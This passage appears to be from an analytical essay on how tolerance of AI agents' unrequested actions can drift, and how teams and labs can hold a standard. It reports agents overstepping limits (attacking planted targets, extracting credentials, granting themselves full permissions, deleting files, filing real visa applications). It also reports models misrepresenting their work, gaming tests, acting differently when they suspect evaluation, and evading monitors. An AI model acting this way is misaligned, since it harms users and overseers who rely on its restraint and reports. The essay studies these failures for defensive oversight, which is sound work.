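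OpenAI's finding doesn't meet the four conditions for normalization, since there is no record of a person seeing the probing during training and excusing it. A grader rewarded the probing, and OpenAI discovered this only afterward. The evidence is good for the training runs OpenAI examined, but those runs were the most likely to show the behavior, and OpenAI already knew what to look for. The tendency may also be much weaker in the products people use. In a test OpenAI built after the breach, running a model with ChatGPT's production software and instructions could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

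OpenAI's next generation seems to have improved instead of inheriting the problem. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some training for two weeks after the breach, including some for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to secure its infrastructure and strengthen alignment training. It also plans to set thresholds for when staff should contain a misbehaving model immediately, correct it during training, or fix the problem before the next run. The technical report doesn't give figures for these thresholds.

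### Training on what users accept

People's tolerance would affect training more directly if a developer rewarded a model whenever users kept its work. Cursor, whose coding tool PocketOS was using, described a system like this in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). Tab suggests edits while a programmer types, and Cursor trains it on whether programmers accept them.

In Cursor's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

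0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model does best by staying silent unless a suggestion has more than a 25 percent chance of being accepted. Cursor reported that the new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate, so training on acceptance made this model more restrained.

Cursor's approach worked because programmers saw every suggestion and could easily reject it. An agent's unrequested edit may sit in a diff that nobody opens. If a model developer counted every surviving edit as accepted, training would reward edits that users missed as well as those they saw and tolerated. Mitchell and colleagues worry about a similar loop, in which approvals from tired reviewers shape the next model. This is still conjecture for agents, and Cursor's result suggests that much depends on whether users can easily reject an output and whether rejection lowers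 the model's reward.

### Better than the last model

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report its results on safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that took part in the Hugging Face breach. Several of the tests measure actions nobody asked for.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
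| Any misaligned outcome, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action in simulated office work | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with rules on when to ask the user | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tried to get past an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get past a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside a hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
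| Serious misbehavior in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Most of these tests deliberately tempt the model, so the rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see. The test in the last row is closer to daily work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, had each model continue them with simulated tools, and used a monitor to flag misbehavior. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

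These are large improvements, but they don't show that Astra is safe enough. It tried to get past a warning nearly one time in five, which is impressive compared with 64 percent but still troubling, even though the test mostly involved low stakes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the comparison its headline claim, describing Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". It also mentions an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, but doesn't give the score a model needs to pass. The system card likewise reports alignment results without giving a maximum acceptable rate.

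OpenAI does set fixed thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't release a model that reaches the "High" level without first sufficiently reducing the associated risks. That threshold concerns what a model can do, so a model could stay below it while deleting files nobody asked it to delete.

A test that compares each model only with the previous one can let a standard slip in small steps, as Alaska Airlines' maintenance intervals grew. Suppose a developer tolerates a new model that oversteps up to 10 percent more often than the last one, because the difference is small and the model is more useful. After eight such generations, the rate could reach 2.1 times the original without any single increase looking alarming.

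It also matters which model comes first, and GPT-5.6 Sol was an easy one to improve on. Forkast reports that METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any public model it had evaluated before. Mowshowitz, in his commentary *GPT-6 Astra*, says Sol was also much worse than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models in the area that covers destructive actions.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran each model 475 times in its hacking tests and counted how often it broke the rules to reach a goal. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates for three successive OpenAI models were 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 percent of runs. The small differences between the OpenAI models could easily be chance, so this test shows no steady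 improvement or worsening before Astra.

### Can the scores be trusted?

A model may behave better when it suspects a test. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. But this doesn't exclude cases where a model suspected a test and didn't write it down. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found awareness in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

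*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the card uses only three evaluations to compare how often Sol and Astra reasoned about being graded or monitored. Mowshowitz rejects drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests of everyday use, and says Anthropic has drawn them too. These objections weaken the claim that Astra has better intentions, but they matter less to the question of whether it deletes fewer files, since everyday tests measure roughly that.

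AISI ran its own test of Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to get harmful code into other people's software projects. When the rules more explicitly forbade internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so it might act differently in a real one. But the result is a good reason not to generalize from OpenAI's scores of zero on one planted target.

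A developer that tracks only the total number of flags can also record progress while one kind of anomaly becomes more common. In the replayed tasks, Astra was flagged less often than Sol overall but more often for searching for credentials. In one of the serious cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

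What counts as "serious" could also change. OpenAI reserves that level for misaligned behavior that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". If users came to expect their agents to borrow credentials and stopped minding, the same action would no longer fit the definition. If a developer then updated its monitor to match, the measured rate of serious misbehavior would fall even if the model behaved exactly as before. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this. The definition is sensible, since users' wishes are a reasonable guide to severity, but it makes the measure depend partly on users' attitudes, which normalization changes.

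One important result got worse from Sol to Astra. Astra's written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehavior to a monitor, and Astra is better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI said it released Astra anyway because the model's alignment scores were better. It also warned that further declines of this kind would soon make the company much less confident that it could detect many forms of misbehavior.

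This decision has some features of normalization. OpenAI says that keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring is a core goal, and it knowingly accepted a departure from that goal. But it justified this by the improvement in alignment, not the absence of harm, and it published the concern instead of reducing it to a line in a summary. The decision would start to resemble NASA's use of flight 41-C if a later system card compared a new model only with Astra and called the result stable.

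### The model OpenAI didn't release

On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned an October launch. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

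Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had regressed in two areas. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

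OpenAI had a more capable model nearly ready to sell, but gave up the release because the model overstepped too often in tests. This is strong evidence against a steady loosening of standards at the company. NASA's managers faced a similar conflict between schedule and safety before *Challenger*, and they asked the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

Jain said the model had got worse than its predecessor and was not reliable enough to release safely. The first failure is relative, while the second implies a bar that doesn't depend on the last model. Outsiders would need the scores and the bar to tell which failure was decisive. If it was the first, GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed partly because GPT-6 Astra had done so well, and the same model might have passed as a successor to Sol. Relative tests can loosen a standard, but they can also tighten it after a good model if the developer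 rejects even small regressions.

OpenAI made this decision about ten weeks after it disclosed the breach, while it was under close scrutiny, so the decision is limited evidence of how the company will act in the long run. NASA also rewrote many of its procedures after *Challenger*, but schedule pressure later returned. A harder test would be how OpenAI handles a promising model that falls slightly short of the standard after a year without incidents.

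Two months later, in November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that tougher requirements were still slowing releases. Outsiders may also find a slipping standard easier to notice than before the breach. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on the same tests of refusals, warnings and planted targets. Anyone who compares each new model with Astra's original scores, as well as the latest ones, can see small regressions add up.

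### Rarer failures and larger losses

Suppose the models really do improve. An operator then sees longer runs without harm and may decide that the agent deserves more access. Each decision can be reasonable and the expected loss can still rise, because it depends on three numbers:

expected loss = number of actions × chance of a failure × damage per failure

Suppose an agent makes 50 unrequested deletions a week, and 1 in 100 destroys something that takes two hours to replace. The team then switches to a new model, and only 1 in 1,000 of its deletions destroys something. Pleased with the improvement, the team lets the agent work on the company's shared drive, where an average loss takes 40 hours to repair.

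| | Old model, project folder | New model, shared drive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a deletion causes a loss | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected losses in a year | 26 | 2.6 |
| Time to repair each loss | 2 hours | 40 hours |
| Expected repair time in a year | 52 hours | 104 hours |
| Chance of a three-month period with no loss | 0.15% | 52% |

The failure rate fell tenfold and the damage per failure rose twentyfold, so the expected loss doubled. The record still looks much cleaner, because the team now has about an even chance of getting through three months without a loss, which would almost never happen with the old model. If the agent also does three times as much work because people trust it more, the expected repair time rises to 312 hours.

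Giving the agent access to the shared drive may still be worthwhile. If the team had switched models but kept the agent in its project folder, it would expect to spend only about 5 hours a year on repairs, so the access adds about 99 hours. That is a good decision if it saves the team 300 hours of work, but the team would be wrong to treat three clean months as evidence that the access carries no risk. To estimate how bad a failure on the shared drive would be, somebody has to look at what is on it.

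A more capable model can do more damage with the same permissions. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Even if it goes outside its task less often than Sol did, it may cause more harm when it does.

The arithmetic is certain, but it is less certain that people respond to fewer failures by granting wider access. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, encourages this response by telling customers that "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". Anthropic's staff intervened less as Claude got better at hard tasks, and its customers' standing permissions grew during 2026. None of this shows that fewer failures were the cause, since deadlines and tiresome prompts would have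 the same effect.

Sometimes the agent grants the access. In another serious case from the replayed tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems and turned off approval for individual actions. The operator would then have a more powerful agent running every hour without ever having decided to expand its access.

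### Starting again with each model

Experience with one model is a poor guide to another. OpenAI reports an extreme example from Apollo Research, which gave Sol and Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. Models of the same generation also differ, though much less. In the simulated office work, without rules on when to ask the user, GPT-5.6 Terra had a misaligned outcome in 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 18.8 percent for Sol.

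If a team grew relaxed while using Astra and then switched to an older model to save money, it would be relying on a different model's record. How much this matters depends on the work. In the replayed coding tasks, which are closer to everyday use than Apollo's test, Sol's rate of serious flags was only about twice Astra's.

AISI found that capability alone doesn't explain why some models break the rules of its tests more often than others. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute says that the techniques used to train a model, including alignment training, substantially affect how much it cheats. An operator therefore can't predict how a new model will behave from its version number or a benchmark score. Asking the model isn't enough either, because the models AISI questioned about their own cheating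 described it as wrong less than half the time.

Operators also get little time to learn about each model. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's system card on September 3, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed nearly eleven weeks later, on November 17. At 50 deletions a week, a team that switched models on both dates would have seen about 540 deletions by Astra. By the rule of three, even if none of them had caused a loss, the team could only have ruled out loss rates above about 1 in 180. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 would have taken 60 weeks with the same model.

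## What keeps the standard from moving?

When a new model arrives every few months, an operator rarely builds up a long enough record to rely on, so the standard for acceptable behavior has to come from something other than the agent's past behavior. A team can start with a written standard, log every departure from it, and grade each one by the harm it could have caused. It can then find out why no harm followed, decide in advance what stops the work, and ask an outsider to compare current practice with the original standard. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on teams that use agents. The evidence comes mostly from aviation, NASA and the AI companies' own incidents.

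### Write it down before the agent starts

If a team writes its rules after watching an agent for a month, the rules will probably permit whatever the agent did that month. In October 2026, three US agencies that deal with technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity published voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises them to tell each agent the scope and limits of its task, and to give it access only to what the task needs. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

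A useful standard can be very short: "The agent may edit files in the help folder. It may not delete a file it didn't create." Software can check both rules, and a stranger could tell a year later whether the agent had followed them. The team should also write down the reason, for example that the live program reads some of these files. If the program later stops reading them, the team has good grounds for dropping the rule. Without a written reason, people may drop it simply because nothing has gone wrong.

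Staff also need a standard for their own response. OpenAI had one on paper well before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) includes a statement from the company that it had formal response plans for AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds and on-call staff. Seven months later, its on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. OpenAI has since concluded that agents' behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so a company can have a plan that doesn't help on-call staff with the event they are handling.

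The standard takes an hour or two to write, but dealing with the harmless work that the first version blocks will take longer. The team should expect to revise it. If the team keeps every old version, with the date and the evidence for each change, somebody can later check whether that evidence was anything more than a few months without an incident.

### Log what did no damage

In 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

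The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings, and NASA runs it. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send in reports, and NASA removes their names before sharing them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI, which they describe as anonymous and no-fault.

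The comparison is imperfect because a pilot who files a report usually admits their own mistake, while an operator reports something an agent did. Operators should therefore fear punishment less, but they may worry about looking careless or losing a useful tool. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a hazard is, since a rise may only mean that more people have decided to report it.

Agents have one advantage over pilots, because software can record every command without anyone volunteering a report. The record has to be kept where the agent can't alter it, and it can't be the agent's own summary, because the agent may call a folder of needed templates "stale". According to an October 2026 summary on METR's *Updates* page, AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and companies should protect their logging tools as security-critical infrastructure.

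METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the largest public collection of departures by agents, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

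The catalogue can't show how often such things happen. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and included only the most interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. A company that logs and publishes its anomalies will look worse than one that does neither, so every company has a reason to log less.

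Collecting the records is also much easier than reading them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents evading monitors in about 2 percent of real coding sessions, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2 percent, perhaps with some overlap. In some of these cases, agents merged code into a project's main version without authorization. At those rates, a company with 500 sessions a week would have up to 20 severe cases to examine. Spending 20 minutes on each of 20 cases would take nearly seven hours, before anyone looked at milder anomalies such as an extra edit.

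Even a company with strong reasons to look can leave an entry unread for months. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that Anthropic did not detect it until late September.

### Forty deleted files

Suppose a team asks an agent to update the help pages of a booking program. The agent works on a developer's copy of the project. It updates the pages but also deletes 40 files that look unused, without being asked. The developer notices and restores them all from version control in six minutes.

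The team grades anomalies from 1 to 4. A grade of 1 means minutes of repair, 2 means hours of staff time, 3 means customers notice, and 4 means a permanent loss. The deletion gets a 1 when graded by its outcome.

The developer then asks what the same action would have done with production access, meaning access to the live system that customers use. She finds that 33 of the files on the list are old drafts and the other seven hold settings that the booking program reads whenever it starts. Without those seven, the live program would fail at its next restart, and she estimates it would take four hours to work out what was missing and restore it. On this basis the deletion gets a 3.

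| | Graded by outcome | Graded by effect in production |
|---|---|---|
| Loss counted | Six minutes of work | Four hours without bookings |
| Grade | 1 | 3 |
| Who hears about it | The developer | The team and the owner of the live system |
| What happens to the agent | It carries on | It can't delete files until someone explains the deletions |
| When the case closes | When the files are back | When a rerun shows that the fix works |
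| Next request for production access | Goes ahead, with no losses on record | Waits for the rerun |

The last row matters most because, if the team grades by outcome, the deletion becomes part of a clean record that supports giving the agent access to the live system. The same deletion there would stop customers from booking.

The grade needs a limit on how much access to imagine, because any action looks terrible if you imagine enough. The deletion that removed a draft would be a catastrophe on a computer that controls a power station, but the booking team's agent will never work on one. A reasonable limit is the widest access that the agent has, is due to get, or could plausibly find for itself. Access it could find should count because the agent at PocketOS found its own way from a test environment to live data.

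The team should keep both grades. A large gap between them means the good result depended heavily on a safeguard or on luck, and the people who maintain the safeguard should know that.

METR's third way of grading incidents is by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest of the four levels covers agents that routine limits on the task would have been enough to stop, and the highest covers agents that resist an active investigation or shutdown. This scale is better for judging an agent that works around a block to delete temporary files. The deletion would do no harm even in production, so a grade based on damage would stay at 1, although the workaround is a bad sign. METR has Claude Opus 4.7 score the incidents within each level, which takes little human effort but means that one AI model helps judge how serious other models' misbehavior was.

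Without a formal grade, people tend to respond only to the near misses that frighten them. In a 2016 study, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined the records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines' safety improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. The study was observational, so other changes at the airlines may have contributed. But its data were real safety records from an industry that takes reporting seriously, which makes it more relevant to practice than a written scenario about a lucky manager.

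Forty files that come back in six minutes are closer to the second kind of near miss. Another 2016 study, by Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues, suggests that people recognize near misses more readily when their organization stresses how important a project is. That is easy to try, but few people will believe that updating help pages is very important. Requiring them to answer "What would this have done on the live system?" on the incident form seems more dependable.

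### Find out why nothing broke

The deletion did no harm because version control covered the folder, but the developer doesn't yet know why the agent deleted the files or whether it would do so again.

She runs the same task 20 times on disposable copies of the project, and the agent deletes settings files in six of them. In its written reasoning, it keeps mentioning an old note in the help folder that describes those files as "legacy". She removes the note, adds an instruction not to delete anything, and runs the task another 20 times without a single deletion. But 20 clean runs are still compatible with a deletion rate of up to 14 percent, so she also removes the agent's permission to delete files in that folder. The work takes an afternoon, which is a long time to spend on a six-minute problem but very little if it prevents a four-hour outage.

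An investigation can also clear the agent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* observes that researchers who looked further into alarming model behavior have mostly found benign explanations. In this case, the agent believed a misleading note. A team that investigates only to find fault will miss such explanations and may tighten a rule unrelated to the problem.

Serious incidents at AI companies take more than an afternoon to investigate. In July 2026 METR proposed that companies systematically log agent misbehavior and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants to know which safeguards were active, whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training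 runs reinforced the behavior. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behavior disappears.

METR acknowledges that such an inquiry could take weeks or months. A company would also have to show outsiders some of its most valuable secrets. That is too much to do for every anomaly, which is another reason to grade them first. But METR's later investigation at OpenAI was much narrower, so even a very prominent incident has not yet received the kind of inquiry METR described.

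### Decide in advance what stops the work

Lund said his company had to prove, the night before *Challenger*'s launch, that the shuttle wasn't ready. OpenAI's rule since the Hugging Face breach puts the burden of proof on those who would let an activity continue. Its monitors read agents' reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. When OpenAI announced the rule in August 2026, it was also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

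This rule might well have changed the June 27 decision. The responders knew that agents really were scanning the network, so they couldn't have called the alert false and would have had to pause the run. But the rule would have applied only if the alert counted as severe, and somebody could still have argued that hacking by agents in a hacking test was a false alarm.

OpenAI plans to close part of that gap by listing the behaviors that staff must escalate. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. Neither has to cause damage to be escalated, so the message board alone would have been enough in May. The plan also specifies who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it. Approval to restart should have its own rule, because OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet so soon after the July restart. The three US agencies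 list checking and strengthening containment as a separate step before agents resume work.

The booking team can use a simpler safeguard. Its software can pause the agent whenever a command would delete more than five files the agent didn't create, so the developer has to decide about the 40 files before they're deleted. She might still approve the deletion without thinking. But the team chose the limit of five when it wasn't under pressure, and anyone who wants to raise it to 50 has to change a file that others can see.

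Pausing work causes delays, sometimes long ones. A help page can wait a few hours, but pausing a large training run leaves expensive computers idle. People who have paused work for three false alarms in a week will be tempted to raise the threshold. The team should therefore record the delay and expense of each pause and what the team found. It can then use these records to debate the threshold at a scheduled review rather than in the middle of an alert.

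### Ask someone who wasn't there

People who approved each small change are badly placed to see how far the standard has moved. Someone from another team can compare the first version of the rules with the current one, and check whether the behavior in last month's logs would have been acceptable under the first. For a small team, this might take two hours every three months. The reviewer needs no special knowledge of AI, but does need permission to record unwelcome findings.

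Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to go further by having safety staff who have the authority to delay a model's release and don't report to the people under pressure to release it. They also recommend that companies reply in writing to anyone who raises a safety objection, and that they treat past successes as "precedent rather than proof". This last recommendation is the weakest, since NASA came to accept worse O-ring damage by relying on precedent. Barkett and colleagues also suggest requiring separate safety evidence for each new generation of models, which avoids this problem.

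Outsiders find things that insiders miss. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. A METR researcher had done similar work at Anthropic in March. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors there with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, the closest equivalent to a model's written reasoning.

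Those exercises tested whether the monitors worked at the time, not whether the rules had loosened over the years. A check for drift also shouldn't depend on one person. Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, had an incident in October 2026 and later listed a gap in oversight during a manager's medical leave as one of the failures.

### Does the law reach harmless anomalies?

A legal duty to report could keep part of the standard from moving, because a company can't relax a statute. For now, the main laws cover very few events that did no damage.

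*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the deadlines. These laws place the duties on developers of the most advanced models, so none would require the booking team to report its 40 files.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier AI developers | 72 hours |
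| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Frontier AI developers | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |

The three state laws use essentially the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout by an agent has clearly met it. Most of California's definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. One part applies even if no one is hurt, but only when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that openly deletes 40 files falls far short of that threshold.

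The Hugging Face breach shows how high the reporting threshold is. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that California officials said the breach didn't meet it. If agents can run code on another company's production servers without triggering a report, the law is unlikely to require one for the message board they used six weeks earlier.

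The EU's rules are less clear. They require a report of any "serious incident", which means death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. The office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, so a regulator may ask for more than the narrowest reading of the definition requires. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI didn't report another incident, involving the software repository RubyGems, and suggests uncertainty about the definition may be part of the reason.

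Researchers often define an incident more broadly than these laws do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes events that could have caused harm but didn't. The US agencies' guidance comes close to this by defining a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's limits on the task or human oversight, whether or not it affects anyone outside. The 40 deletions might qualify, depending on what "significant" means. The guidance reserves the term "control near miss" for events that nearly became control incidents, such as an agent almost getting past a limit, so an agent that crosses the limit without doing damage has caused an incident rather than a near miss.

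The same guidance sets up channels for reporting both kinds of event to the government, but it is voluntary. It also lists a common severity score as future work, so two companies could grade the same deletion differently.

Some companies already publish harmless cases. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported this to the government and disclosed it in October. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) recounts a similar incident at Trajectory Labs, which gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI for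 answers and impersonated its staff. Both organizations published accounts, though no regulator had asked for any.

Neely argues that each was open partly because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, but that pressure exists only when an agent's action reaches somebody else. Only the booking team saw the 40 deletions, so it can forget them without anybody contradicting it.

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements that give companies some legal protection for candid early reports. Hoefer explains that companies may need this protection because a good report records what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to read. Aviation's system addresses this problem by protecting individuals who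 report unintentional violations. Giving a large company the same protection could let it report a known hazard and then leave it in place, so GovAI wants regulators to check that companies carry out the fixes they promise.

A wider duty for frontier developers would still not cover many operators. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that openly available models and the agents built on them also urgently need independent incident reporting. An ordinary team would probably do more good by reporting to the company whose agent it uses than by reporting to a government, since the company can change the product for everyone.

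### Won't people stop reading the reports?

Logging everything could cause the same alert fatigue as permission prompts. This is a serious objection to any plan that sends each anomaly to a person.

Interruption is a weaker objection to recording anomalies than to sending alerts about them, because a log entry interrupts nobody until someone opens it. The booking team could have software record every departure from expected behavior and give it a provisional grade, send grades 3 and 4 to a person at once, and leave the rest in the log. The team would then receive a few alerts that are usually worth reading, and would have the full record if the same small anomaly kept coming back.

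The sorting may be wrong. The software would probably have given the 40 deletions a grade of 1 at first, because it wouldn't know which files the live program reads. The team can reduce this risk by reading a random sample of the low grades. If the log gains 400 low-graded entries a month and eight of them should be graded 3, reading 20 at random gives about a 34 percent chance of finding at least one of the eight in a month, and 92 percent over six months. Detection is slow, but the reading takes about an hour a month and doesn't depend on anyone feeling suspicious.

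Reviewers also need to see that their work leads to changes. If a year of reports has changed no rule and fixed no permission, they will reasonably conclude that reading the reports is pointless.

### Who checks the automated check?

Automating the review avoids fatigue, and Anthropic's automated check caught far more planted commands than its human testers did. But people choose what the software blocks. A developer who finds a block annoying can add an exception, and a manager can raise the threshold after a week of false alarms. Each change looks reasonable, as adding 200 flight hours between lubrications did at Alaska Airlines. The check may also loosen unintentionally if the company replaces its model with one that blocks fewer actions.

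This kind of drift is easier to measure in software than in human reviewers, who would remember the cases if they were tested on them again. The team can save a fixed set of past actions that the check ought to stop, including the command that deleted the 40 files, and retest the check on them whenever somebody changes it. If the first version stopped 38 of 40 saved actions and the current one stops 31, the standard has moved, whatever the reasons for each exception.

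The saved set contains only tricks that somebody has already seen, and the agents that got back onto the internet in July 2026 used a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about. The team has to add new cases without removing old ones. The set should also include harmless actions, because otherwise a check that blocks everything would get a perfect score. Someone whose work the check doesn't interrupt should maintain the set, since deleting an awkward test case is the easiest way to loosen the standard without appearing to.
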